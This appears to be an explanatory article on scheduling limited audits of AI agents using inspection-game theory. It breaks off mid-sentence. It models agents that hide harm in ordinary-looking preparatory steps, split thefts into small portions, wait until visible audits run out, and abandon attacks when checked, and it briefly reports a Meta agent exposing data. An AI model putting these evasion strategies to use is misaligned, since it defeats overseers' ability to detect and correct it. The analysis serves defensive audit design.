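# Auditing AI agents when harm takes several steps: game models and the use of a limited audit budget

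## The basic audit game, and what changes when harm takes several steps

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files, calling other programs and sending messages. Each action is a step, and the full record of steps and results from one run on one task is a trajectory. Because trajectories get long, companies that run many agents usually put a monitor between the agent and the human reader. A monitor is a quick automatic check, often another AI model, that gives each step or trajectory a suspicion score. An audit is a slower, more laborious check in which a reader, usually a person, carefully reads a step or trajectory and decides whether something is wrong. The audit budget is the number of audits an organisation can carry out in a given period.

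Over five months, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents processed tens of millions of trajectories, IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to people for review, and many of those came from the company's own deliberate tests. Even out of only ten million, that is one in ten thousand. People could not realistically have read everything, since ten million trajectories at ten minutes each would keep 2,000 people busy full time for the whole five months. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

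A person can instead approve each step as it comes, but this gets harder as tasks grow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Among new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. This may be partly because experienced users take on more complex tasks, but it is also because people don't want to approve several hundred actions by hand.

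People studied how to catch hidden violations with a limited number of checks long before AI agents existed. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call this probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the work that followed on nuclear safeguards and later arms treaties. The method also spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards on the assumption that a model might work against its operators, applies the same reasoning to AI agents.

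These problems are games because the other side chooses where to put the violation. In ordinary quality control, faults occur by accident, so a simple random sample represents them fairly. An inspector facing an opponent needs a sampling plan that still works after the opponent has adapted to it.

### One audit and two targets

The simplest audit game allows one harmful act and one check. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes it using the example of a hospital where an employee may look at patients' records without good reason and the hospital can investigate only some of the accesses. There are n targets. The auditor checks one, the other player attacks one, and the payoffs depend on which target was attacked and whether the auditor checked it. For an AI agent, a target could be a step, a file or a whole trajectory. The model represents the agent as a player that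 picks its best response, which is the option with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose there are two targets, a production database and a test server. An attack that the auditor misses is worth 4 to the agent in the database and 1 on the test server. If the auditor catches it, the agent loses 1 in either place. The payoffs are zero-sum, meaning that whatever the agent gains the auditor loses. The agent's payoffs are then:

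| | Agent attacks database | Agent attacks test server |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks database | −1 | 1 |
| Auditor checks test server | 4 | −1 |

If the auditor always checks the same target, the agent can gain by attacking the other one. It gains 1 from attacking the test server if the auditor always checks the database, and 4 from attacking the database if the auditor always checks the test server. Choosing by coin toss is also worse for the auditor than always checking the database, because the agent can attack the database and expect ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5.

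The auditor can do better with an uneven lottery. A lottery over actions is called a mixed strategy. Let the auditor check the database with probability p and the test server with probability 1 − p. The agent then expects

database: 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p

test server: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

As p rises, the database becomes less attractive to the agent and the test server more attractive. The agent will choose the target with the higher expected payoff, so the auditor wants to make that payoff as small as possible, which happens when the two payoffs are equal. Setting 4 − 5p = 2p − 1 gives p = 5/7. The agent then expects 3/7, or about 0.43, from either target, less than half of what it would get under the best fixed rule.

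The agent can do the same calculation. If it attacks the database with probability 2/7 and the test server with probability 5/7, the auditor expects to lose 3/7 whichever target it checks. Neither player can now gain by changing only its own strategy, which is what makes this pair of strategies an equilibrium. The agent usually attacks the less valuable target because the auditor usually checks the other one.

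In this equilibrium, the auditor catches the agent with probability (2/7 × 5/7) + (5/7 × 2/7) = 20/49, or 41%. With the coin toss, the auditor would catch the agent 50% of the time but lose more than three times as much (1.5 against 0.43), because the misses would be in the database. A high catch rate is therefore a poor goal on its own when targets differ in value.

Both players arrive at 3/7 because of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other can hold it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the theorem and shows how to compute the strategies with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when there are many targets. The agent's best response is the worst case for the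 auditor, so an agent that is confused or follows a goal nobody thought of cannot push the expected loss above 3/7, as long as the auditor's own losses are the ones in the table.

### Announcing the policy

The auditor could publish the figure of 5/7 in advance and the agent would still expect 3/7 from either target, so knowing the odds would not help it. Fixing and announcing a randomised audit policy before the agent chooses is called commitment, or Stackelberg leadership, after the economist who studied firms that move first. The auditor must still keep the outcome of the draw secret, because an agent that knew today's check would fall on the database would choose the test server.

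In zero-sum games, the best strategy to announce is the same as the equilibrium strategy, as Conitzer shows, so announcing it neither helps nor hurts. Announcing a binding strategy can help when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed, as in a small example of Conitzer's. A leader chooses Up or Down, a follower chooses Left or Right, and the payoffs (leader's first) are 1 and 1 for Up-Left, 3 and 0 for Up-Right, 0 and 0 for Down-Left, and 2 and 1 for Down-Right. Up gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower answers Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a lottery that plays Down with 51% probability and Up otherwise, which is just enough to keep the follower on Right and gives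 the leader an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

Auditors face a similar temptation. If the agent behaves well because audits are likely, each audit looks like wasted money, and an auditor free to reconsider would start skipping them. That would change the agent's best response. The agent will keep behaving as the auditor wants only if the auditor cannot quietly drop the audit policy.

An auditor may not know whether the agent has seen the policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines whether this matters in a family of games modelled on airport police and air marshals. It mostly doesn't matter when the attacker hits a single target. Under a mild condition (a guard who can cover a group of targets may also cover only part of it), the best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy for the game without announcements, so the defender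 can use it in either case. This result fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and in the paper's simulations of such games the two strategies differed relatively often. Multi-step attacks are attacks on several targets, so an auditor who faces them has to consider more carefully whether the agent has seen the policy.

### Choosing the punishment as well

Blocki and colleagues add a second decision for the auditor, a punishment rate x between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, which the attacker pays if the audit finds the attack. Suppose the auditor checks target i with probability pᵢ, and let Aᵢ and Uᵢ be the agent's payoffs from attacking it when it is audited and unaudited. The agent then expects

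pᵢ(Aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Uᵢ

The auditor's expected payoff has the same form, with its own values for an audited and an unaudited attack, minus a penalty ax that applies whether or not there is an attack. In the hospital, this penalty represents the damage that a fearful workplace does to ordinary work. The model can also include a dummy target worth zero to everybody, which represents the agent's option of attacking nothing.

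In the example of the database and the test server, punishment raises the agent's loss on being caught from 1 to 1 + x. The two expected payoffs become 4 − (5 + x)p and (2 + x)p − (1 + x), which are equal at p = (5 + x)/(7 + 2x). Full punishment (x = 1) gives p = 2/3, and the agent then expects 4 − 6 × 2/3 = 0 from attacking either target, the same as from doing nothing. By convention the agent breaks such ties in the auditor's favour, though a slightly larger punishment would make the convention unnecessary. Deterrence removes the auditor's expected loss of 3/7, but full punishment reduces its payoff by a, so full punishment is worthwhile if a is below 3/7. The auditor also checks the database 67% of the time instead of 71%, because the heavier penalty makes each check a stronger deterrent.

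The punishment rate makes the game harder to solve because the agent's payoff contains the product of p and x, both of which the auditor chooses. Blocki and colleagues solve a separate problem for each target, assuming that target is the agent's best response, and then take the solution that is best for the auditor. Binary search for x can fail because the auditor's result may rise, fall and rise again as x grows. Their method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in a reasonable time.

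The numbers above apply only if an AI agent has something to lose from a penalty, a question the hospital did not face with its employees. The other parts of the model carry over more easily. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several auditors who can each check only certain targets, as when one team handles financial violations and another handles privacy. This limits the lottery. If only two people can judge changes to the payment code and there are five such changes, the five audit probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, however many other auditors are free.

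The agent still attacks only one target. Blocki and colleagues leave an adversary that attacks several targets for later work.

### Four ways in which steps add up to harm

An agent on a long task can take many harmful steps, and what the auditor should do depends on how those steps combine. For example, suppose the auditor checks 4 randomly chosen steps of a 20-step trajectory and, for now, that it always recognises a harmful step when it checks one.

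Sometimes a single step is enough to cause harm, such as a message that sends a password to a stranger. The four audits miss that step with probability 16/20, or 80%, and would miss it more often in a longer trajectory. If any one of several steps could cause the harm, and only one is guarded, the attacker can switch to another, as in the one-action game with steps as the targets.

Other attacks are chains, in which all k steps must go through. Suppose the agent has to gain access, find a file, copy it, disguise it and send it out, and the attack fails if the auditor catches any of these five steps. Of the 4,845 ways to choose 4 steps to audit from 20, only 1,365 miss all five harmful ones, so the attack gets past the auditor 28% of the time. If the auditor knows one step that every version of the attack must include, a single audit there is enough. In the earlier example of the database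 and the test server, suppose the harm requires attacking both. With the same budget as before, the one audit always lands on one of them, so the agent always loses 1 and the attack isn't worth starting.

This calculation is too favourable to the auditor, because a step in a chain may look ordinary by itself. If an audit recognises such a step only one time in ten, the five-step attack escapes about 90% of the time, more often than the single blatant step. Anthropic met a related limit in its study of agents. Where it could see only separate tool calls, it could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

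A third pattern is the running total, where harm comes once the agent has accumulated some critical amount. The classic case is the theft of nuclear material in small portions until there is enough for a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the highest reward to the theft that completes the sequence. Here the agent can choose the size of its portions. If it needs ten units and takes them in two portions of five, the four audits miss both 63% of the time. If it takes ten portions of one unit, the audits miss all ten only 4% of the time, so with perfect audits the agent should take a few large portions. But small portions are harder to recognise. If an audit spots a one-unit portion only one time in ten, all ten small thefts escape 81% of the time, and the agent should split the amount up. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty, which is one reason they also compare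 a plant's recorded inventory with what is physically there.

Finally, each step may do its own separate damage. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a company that may dump truckloads of toxic waste in a river, at most one a day, and an inspector who can watch on only some days. Each time the inspector catches a truck, the company pays a penalty and the game continues. With 20 days, 4 inspections and 5 dumpings, the inspector catches 4 × 5/20 = 1 truck on average, and the other four loads end up in the river. Since there is no final step to block or threshold to defend, each audit can prevent or punish only the damage from the step it checks.

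Separate damage also changes how the auditor should split the checks in the two-target example. Suppose the agent can attack both the database and the test server, and keeps whatever it gains from the one the auditor doesn't check. Attacking both then gives the agent 0 if the auditor checks the database (−1 + 1) and 3 if the auditor checks the test server (4 − 1), for an expected gain of 3(1 − p). At the old p = 5/7, this is 6/7, twice the previous value of the game. The auditor's best reply is to raise p to 4/5, where the agent expects 3/5 whether it attacks both targets or only the test server. When the agent has more opportunities, the auditor should check the valuable target more often, but still loses more than before.

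### What else the model has to fix

The last result assumes that catching one attack does not wipe out the gain from the other. If it did, attacking both would always fail, because one audit always hits one of the two, and p = 5/7 would be right again. Details like this determine which game the auditor is in. Avenhaus and Krieger sort inspection games by the inspector's aim, the treatment of time, whether each side plans everything at the start or adjusts as it goes, and the kinds of error that can occur in an inspection. They count 36 combinations, and nobody has analysed all of them.

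For AI agents, the outcome of an audit game depends heavily on what the agent and the auditor can each observe. An agent can tell that someone is checking it if it has to wait for approval, but not if a person reads its trajectory a week later. In the smuggling version of Dresher's game, Ferguson and Melolidakis assume that the smuggler knows the number of inspections and learns of each one as it happens, so the smuggler can wait until they have run out. Blocki and colleagues assume that an outside source, such as a journalist or a government agency, reveals the attacks that the auditor missed. There may be no such source for an agent's steps inside a company's systems, in which case the auditor never finds out how much the audits have missed.

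The value of a late audit also depends on whether the harm can be undone. If it can, an audit after the run may do almost as well as one before the step takes effect. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). This gives some support to late audits, but the estimate comes from a model's classification of single actions, and a run of reversible steps can still end in irreversible harm. For example, closing a data leak does not undo the disclosure of anything people have already read. Tech Policy Press reported that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

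An agent may also be able to stop halfway. The early steps of a chain attack are often the least incriminating, so an agent that can see an audit coming and drop the plan has risked little, and the auditor finds only a few odd but defensible steps. Starting is riskier if the attack loses its value unless the agent finishes it quickly, or if the early steps already leave clear traces. The audit schedule should therefore depend on how safely the agent can abandon the attack, even when the final harm is the same.

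Von Stengel's game, like Dresher's, ends the first time an audit catches a violation, which suits a treaty violation better than a truckload of waste dumped in a river. Withdrawing an agent after one bad step is close to von Stengel's case, but if the operator only deletes the bad change and lets the agent continue, the situation is closer to the waste example. The penalty for being caught also matters. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to gain more from a violation than it will lose from the consequences.

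Audits can also raise false alarms. If the auditor stops a run over a harmless step, the operator loses the work and the agent loses whatever it would have got for finishing. Both sides are worse off, so the payoffs are no longer zero-sum. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, when the only aim is to find a violation as early as possible and there are no false alarms, the best inspection plan depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. If the model includes false alarms, or the aim is deterrence, someone has to estimate what each side stands to gain and lose, which is much harder to measure.

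## Scheduling a fixed number of audits over time

Suppose an agent works for ten days and the auditor has time for three audits. If the agent notices each audit, using all three in the first three days leaves it free to do anything for the next seven. Saving them for the last three days leaves the first seven unaudited. Any fixed timetable has this problem, so the auditor needs to decide at random each day whether to audit, with a probability that depends on how many days and audits are left.

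Dresher solved two versions of this problem, one with an agent that wants to break the rules once and one with an agent that breaks them as often as it can. Von Stengel allows any number of violations and gives each its own reward, so one model can cover both a chain of steps that is rewarded only at the end and a series of separate thefts.

### The choice in each period

The game lasts n periods, which could be days, hours or tasks. The auditor has m audits and can use at most one per period. The agent can commit up to k violations, also at most one per period. Its first successful violation earns R₁, its second R₂, and so on, and it keeps what it has earned even if the auditor catches it later. An audit always detects a violation in the period it covers, but reveals nothing about earlier periods. If the auditor catches a violation, the game ends and the agent loses b times the reward it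 was trying to get. When b = 1, the agent loses as much as it would have gained from success, and when b = 0, the only consequence is that the game ends.

The game is zero-sum for now. Let V(n, m, k) be the agent's expected gain from the remaining periods, which is also the auditor's expected loss, and let R be the reward for the next violation. Both players choose at the same time, and the agent's gains are:

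| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | V(n − 1, m − 1, k) | −bR |
| Auditor does not audit | V(n − 1, m, k) | R + V(n − 1, m, k − 1) |

Three of the four outcomes lead to a smaller game of the same kind. This continues until the auditor can audit every remaining period, so the agent complies and gains nothing, or until the audits run out, so the agent takes as many of the remaining rewards as time allows.

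The smallest case has two periods, one audit and one violation worth 1, with b = 1. If the auditor audits today with probability p, an agent that complies today has an expected gain of p, because it gains 1 tomorrow if the audit has been used and nothing otherwise. An agent that violates today has an expected gain of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. These expected gains are equal at p = 1/3, so the auditor should audit today with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the audit for tomorrow. The agent's expected gain is then 1/3.

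Longer games could be solved backwards in the same way, but von Stengel found a formula. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n, and define

s(n, m) = bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + C(n, 2)bᵐ⁻² + … + C(n, m)

t(n, m, k) = R₁C(n − 1, m) + R₂C(n − 2, m) + … + RₖC(n − k, m)

The agent's expected gain is V = t(n, m, k)/s(n, m). When fewer audits than periods remain, the auditor should audit the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

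### Three audits in ten periods

With n = 10, m = 3 and b = 1, s(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. The expected loss then depends on how the violations pay:

| | Rewards | t(10, 3, k) | Auditor's expected loss | Chance that the agent violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act suffices | 1 | 84 | 84/176 = 0.48 | 8% |
| Three acts for one prize | 0, 0, 1 | 35 | 35/176 = 0.20 | 39% |
| Three acts that each pay | 1, 1, 1 | 84 + 56 + 35 = 175 | 175/176 = 0.99 | 17% |

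Making the agent complete three acts instead of one cuts the expected loss by more than half. A chain of five acts would cut the loss to C(5, 3)/176 = 0.06, and a chain of eight could never succeed because the audits leave only seven periods open. When each of three acts brings its own reward, the loss is about twice that of a single act, rather than three times, because an agent caught at any point loses the later rewards.

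The auditor's first move is the same in all three cases. Since s(9, 2) = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, the auditor should audit the first period with probability 46/176, or 26%. The agent's first move varies widely. An agent that needs one act can wait, but one that needs three has to start early. If it is caught at the first act, which has no payoff, it loses only the chance to continue, so it starts in the first period 39% of the time.

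After the first period, the probability of an audit depends on how many periods and audits remain. In period 2, it is 37/130 (28%) if the auditor did not audit in period 1 and 9/46 (20%) if it did. An auditor who still has all three audits should audit the next period with probability 7/15 (47%) if four periods remain, and should audit every period if three remain.

When the penalty b is 0, the right schedule is to pick three of the ten periods uniformly at random, which gives the first period a 30% chance of an audit. A heavier penalty moves the audits later, lowering that chance to 26% at b = 1 and 17% at b = 4. A small chance of an audit is enough to deter an early violation when the penalty is heavy, but no penalty deters an agent that knows the audits have run out, so the auditor has more reason to keep some in reserve. The expected loss from a single violation also falls as the penalty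 rises, from 0.70 at b = 0 to 0.48 at b = 1 and 0.16 at b = 4. With only one audit in ten periods and b = 1, each of the first nine periods has an audit probability of 1/11 and the last has 2/11.

When the auditor can choose how many audits to make, a heavier penalty can lead to fewer audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to an AI model that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its work. In equilibrium, the auditor checks less often when the solver's penalty is larger, and how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments with this kind of game, inspectors did check less when penalties were higher, but offenders responded to the penalties more than they would in equilibrium. The percentages in the table for the agent's first move are therefore better used as a benchmark than as a forecast.

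### Why the schedule does not depend on the agent's plan

The rewards appear in t, but the audit probability depends only on s. An agent that complies until the auditor has used all three audits, and then takes everything it can, shows why this works. Under the schedule above, at least one period remains after the last audit with probability 84/176, at least two with probability 56/176, and at least three with probability 35/176. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 84/176 for an agent that needs one free period, 35/176 for an agent that needs three, and (84 + 56 + 35)/176 for an agent that earns 1 in each of up to three free periods. These equal the expected gains in the table.

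Violating in the first period gives the same results. An agent with one act succeeds with probability 130/176 and gets caught with probability 46/176, so its expected gain is (130 − 46)/176 = 84/176. An agent that needs three acts loses nothing if the auditor catches the first. If the auditor misses it, the agent needs two more acts in nine periods against three audits, which is worth 35/130. Its expected gain is therefore 130/176 × 35/130 = 35/176. If the agent gains from every act, the later acts add 91/176 to the 84/176 from the first, for a total of 175/176. The same audit probability therefore makes all three agents indifferent between acting and waiting. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for this but found none better than the algebra. Dresher calculated the values of both games in 1962 but not the audit probabilities. If he had calculated them, he would probably have noticed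 that they were the same.

This matters because the auditor usually cannot tell how far an attack has got. After a period without an audit, the agent may have three acts left or only two. The auditor's best odds are the same in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which one it is in. If the agent has already finished, no audit can help, so the auditor loses nothing by assuming that violations are still to come. Von Stengel shows that the schedule and the expected loss stay the same when the auditor never learns what it missed, as is often the case with AI agents.

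The pattern of harm still affects how large the audit budget should be. A fourth audit raises s to 386. It reduces the expected loss from 0.48 to 126/386 = 0.33 if one act suffices, from 0.20 to 35/386 = 0.09 for the chain, and from 0.99 to 231/386 = 0.60 if each of three acts causes harm on its own. The reduction is almost four times as large for the three separate acts as for the chain.

### Announcing the schedule

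In the models so far, the auditor gains whatever the agent loses when caught. In practice, a catch is usually bad for both, because it means the audits failed to deter the agent. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied an inspector who also loses from a catch but can announce the odds of inspection in advance. The other side cannot openly threaten to cheat, because it has promised to comply.

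Von Stengel extends this to many violations. Suppose the auditor loses a times a violation's reward when it catches the violation, with a between 0 and 1, so that a catch is still better than a miss. Without commitment, the auditor uses the same schedule as before, but its expected loss is t divided by a version of s with −a in place of b. For a = 1/2, this version of s is −0.125 + 2.5 − 22.5 + 120 = 99.875, and the expected loss from a single act rises to 84/99.875 = 0.84. If the auditor commits to the schedule, the loss falls back to 84/176 = 0.48. The odds and the agent's gain are the same in both cases.

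Commitment helps the auditor because it changes how the agent behaves. Without it, the agent violates some of the time in equilibrium, because an auditor facing a fully compliant agent would stop auditing. Once the auditor has committed to its audit probabilities, the agent complies as long as any audits remain, assuming, as is usual, that it breaks ties in the auditor's favour. After the last audit, it takes every reward it has time for. The 0.48 is the chance that the third audit comes before the final period. Because commitment postpones violations until the audits run out, a clean record up to then is poor evidence of what the agent will do next.

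The agent also has to believe the stated audit probabilities. Von Stengel assumes that a device with verifiable probabilities, such as a roulette wheel, decides whether to audit, and that the auditor follows its result in every period, even when an audit looks pointless. The convention that an indifferent agent complies is harder to rely on with many different agents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lets the auditor commit to a policy, but guarantees the policy's performance in the worst equilibrium that could follow, even if that is one in which agents misreport.

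### Audits that the agent cannot see or count

All of these results assume that the agent sees each audit, which it won't if a person reads its trajectory afterwards. An agent that can't see the audits can't wait for them to run out. In the two-period game, hiding the audit lowers the agent's expected gain from 1/3 to zero, because the auditor can audit either period with equal probability. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that an agent planning one violation always expects more when it can see the audits, however many periods and audits there are.

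In the ten-period example, the auditor could secretly choose three periods to audit at random, which can be done in 120 ways. The agent's expected gain from a single act is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. For the chain, 35 of the choices miss all three acts and 21 miss the first two but catch the third, so the expected gain is (35 − 21)/120 ≈ 0.12. The same method gives 0.75 for three acts that each bring their own gain.

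If secrecy is impossible, the auditor can get some of the same benefit by letting the number of audits vary. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number with an overall frequency. With an independent 30% chance of an audit in every period, there are still three audits on average, but past audits give no information about future ones. A single act again yields 0.40, the chain yields 0.7² × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20, and three separate acts yield 0.4 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 0.88.

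| Auditor's expected loss | Three audits, visible | Three audits, hidden | 30% chance in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act suffices | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Three acts for one prize | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Three acts that each pay | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The difference is larger when penalties are heavy. At b = 4, a single act against hidden or independent audits has an expected gain of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the agent doesn't try it. Against three visible audits, the agent still expects to gain 0.16, because it can wait until the last audit has passed before acting. Independent draws make the workload uneven, with no audits on some runs and six on others. This is a small problem for a company with many agents, since the total over 1,000 runs of ten periods would usually be within about 100 of 3,000.

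*Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies a repeated game in which an inspector can check at most one of two agents in each period. The inspector's capacity renews every period, so there is no fixed stock of inspections to use up. *A sequential Stackelberg game for dynamic inspection problems* (Guzmán, Riffo and colleagues, 2022) considers inspectees who tell each other about visits as they happen. It models one inspector who announces the whole sequence of visits at the start and another whose visits depend on the earlier ones.

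Reading trajectories later can't stop the agent partway, and this drawback can outweigh the benefit of secrecy. Suppose the agent completes all three separate acts before anyone reads them, keeps the rewards from those the auditor misses, and loses 1 for each one the auditor finds. It then expects to gain 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.2, more than it would get against three visible audits that could stop it.

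### Preparatory acts

The figure of 0.20 for the chain depends on the penalty being proportional to the reward. The first two acts earn nothing, so an agent caught at either of them loses only the chance to continue. In practice, an operator who finds an agent copying credentials it has no use for would probably withdraw or retrain it, even if it had not reached the final step.

A smaller game, with three periods, one audit and two acts that together earn a prize of 1, shows how a fixed penalty changes the result. With the proportional penalty and b = 1, the agent expects C(1, 1)/(1 + 3) = 1/4, and the auditor audits the first period with probability 1/4. With a fixed penalty, the agent loses 1 if caught at either act. Let p be the probability that the auditor audits the first period. If the agent waits in that period, it gains 1 if the audit happens then and otherwise has too little time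 left, so it expects p. If it acts, it loses 1 with probability p and otherwise reaches the two-period game worth 1/3, so it expects −p + (1 − p)/3. These expected gains are equal at p = 1/7, so the agent's expected gain falls from 1/4 to 1/7.

The auditor's schedule now depends on the agent's plan, since the first-period probability would still be 1/4 if the agent needed only one act. Von Stengel proves that, within this kind of game, the schedule does not depend on the number of violations only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. For other penalties, nobody has found a general way to turn the solution for an informed auditor into one for an uninformed auditor.

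For AI agents, the low figure for chains can also err in the other direction, because preparatory steps often look ordinary. If an audit can recognise only the last of the three acts, the agent can do the first two without being caught, even when audited. Under the original schedule, its expected gain would then rise from 0.20 to 0.48, the same as if the attack needed only one act. An auditor who knew the structure of the attack could skip the first two periods, when the final act is impossible, and use all three audits on the other eight. This would limit the agent's expected gain to C(7, 3)/s(8, 3) = 35/93 = 0.38, still almost twice the original figure. The low figure for chains therefore overstates the agent's gain if preparatory acts are recognisable and heavily punished, and understates it if they look like normal work.

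The limit of one violation per period can also make the results look too good. An agent can take many steps in an hour, so it may complete the whole chain within an hour-long period. The three acts then count as one, and the expected loss is 0.48 again. If each act earns its own reward, the agent can collect all three at once and expects 1.43, about three times 0.48, compared with 0.99 when it has to spread them out. The periods therefore have to be short enough that an agent can't finish an attack within one.

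### When the agent continues after a catch

If the operator lets the agent carry on after a catch, the waste-dumping game of Ferguson and Melolidakis is a better guide. In this game, a company can dispose of each load of waste legally at a cost of q, or dump it illegally and pay a fine of 1 if the inspector catches it. If the company has a load for every day, the inspector should inspect each day with probability q, however many days and inspections are left, as long as there are fewer inspections than days. The company's choice today does not affect its position tomorrow, so the inspector only has to make the expected fine equal to the cost of legal disposal.

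With twenty days, one inspection and q = 1/2, the inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with twenty periods, one audit and b = 1, the first-period probability would be 1/21. The early inspection does little to protect the river, since the company expects to pay only about 1 in total, while legal disposal of all twenty loads would cost 10. Saving the inspection for later would not help either, because catching the company does not stop it from dumping again. An operator who always lets the agent continue should therefore not use a schedule designed for a game that ends when a violation is caught.

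### Missed violations and false alarms

Real audits can miss violations. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game for an agent planning one violation, with any number of periods and audits, when each audit misses a violation with probability β. If the reward is 1 and β is below b/(1 + b), the formulas above still apply once the penalty b is replaced by b(1 − β) − β, which is the agent's average loss when it violates during an audit. With b = 1 and β = 0.2, the effective penalty is 0.6, and the expected loss in the ten-period example rises from 0.48 to 0.56.

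At β = 0.5 the effective penalty is zero and the expected loss is 0.70. At higher β, the agent would violate even if it knew the auditor was checking that period. The best schedule is then a plain random draw, and the agent is certain to violate at some point, with equal probability in each period. At β = 0.9 the loss is 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.94, so three audits barely reduce it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, finds the same threshold in a game with a single decision. If an agent gains ten times as much from a successful violation as it loses when caught, verification deters it only if the chance of a miss is below 1 in 11. The effect of misses is less clear for attacks with several acts, because an agent that survives an audit can continue, and von Stengel leaves this case for later work.

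False alarms make the problem harder because they make complying less attractive to the agent. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game with both false alarms and missed violations for any number of periods, but only for a single audit. If the auditor can't commit to a strategy in advance, the agent still violates some of the time. Avenhaus shows that in the game with a single decision, the auditor can prevent this by announcing how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the auditor should choose the lowest false alarm rate at which violating is no better for the agent than complying. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time and derives criteria for choosing the procedure.

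There may be no false alarm rate that deters a violation if the violation is profitable enough. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example with two periods and one inspection that the agent cannot see, in which the agent loses 10 if it is caught and 3 if there is a false alarm. For a test of fixed accuracy, the inspector can deter a violation worth 4 or 6 by announcing the right false alarm rate, but no rate deters a violation worth 12.

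## Auditing single steps or whole trajectories

The schedules so far specify when to audit but not how much of the record each audit should cover. Suppose a company has 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps each, and its auditors have time to read 1,000 steps. They could read 50 whole trajectories, or 1,000 steps picked at random from all the trajectories. Either way, they read 5% of the record. Which plan catches more attacks depends mostly on what an auditor can tell from a single step.

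### When one recognised step is enough

Suppose the budget covers a share f of all steps, and a trajectory contains an attack with k harmful steps. An auditor who reads a harmful step recognises it with probability d, independently of the others. The auditor chooses steps at random, so the position of the harmful steps in the trajectory doesn't affect the chance of detection.

If the audits are scattered, the auditor reads and recognises any given harmful step with probability fd. The attack escapes only if this fails to happen for all k steps. If the auditor reads whole trajectories, it opens the right one with probability f and then misses all k steps with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. The chances of catching the attack are therefore

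scattered steps: 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ

whole trajectories: f(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)

With f = 0.05, k = 5 and d = 0.8, scattering catches the attack with probability 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%. Reading whole trajectories catches it with probability 0.05 × (1 − 0.2⁵) = 5.0%.

Under both plans, the auditor recognises the same number of harmful steps on average, kfd = 0.2 per attack. But an auditor who reads a whole trajectory containing an attack recognises about four of the five harmful steps, when one would have been enough to catch the attack. Audits of scattered single steps rarely find two steps of the same attack, so the same number of recognised steps covers more attacks.

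Scattering can never do worse under these assumptions. To see this, write 1 − fd as f(1 − d) + (1 − f) × 1, which is a weighted average of 1 − d and 1. The function yᵏ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, so its value at an average is no higher than the average of its values:

(1 − fd)ᵏ ≤ f(1 − d)ᵏ + (1 − f)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ ≥ f(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)

The two methods catch the same share of attacks when k = 1, because an attack with only one harmful step can't be caught twice in a full reading. Their catch rates are also close when harmful steps are hard to recognise. With d = 0.1, scattering catches 2.5% of five-step attacks and whole-trajectory audits catch 2.0%.

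The auditor can do slightly better still by reading exactly one random step from each of the 1,000 runs, so that no run gets two checks while another gets none. This catches a five-step attack with probability 5/20 × 0.8 = 20%.

### When the auditor has to see two steps together

Many harmful steps prove nothing alone. An agent may have good reason to open a file of customer records, and good reason to send an email, and the auditor might only object after seeing that the one went into the other. Suppose that the auditor must recognise at least two of the five harmful steps to catch the attack. The chances become

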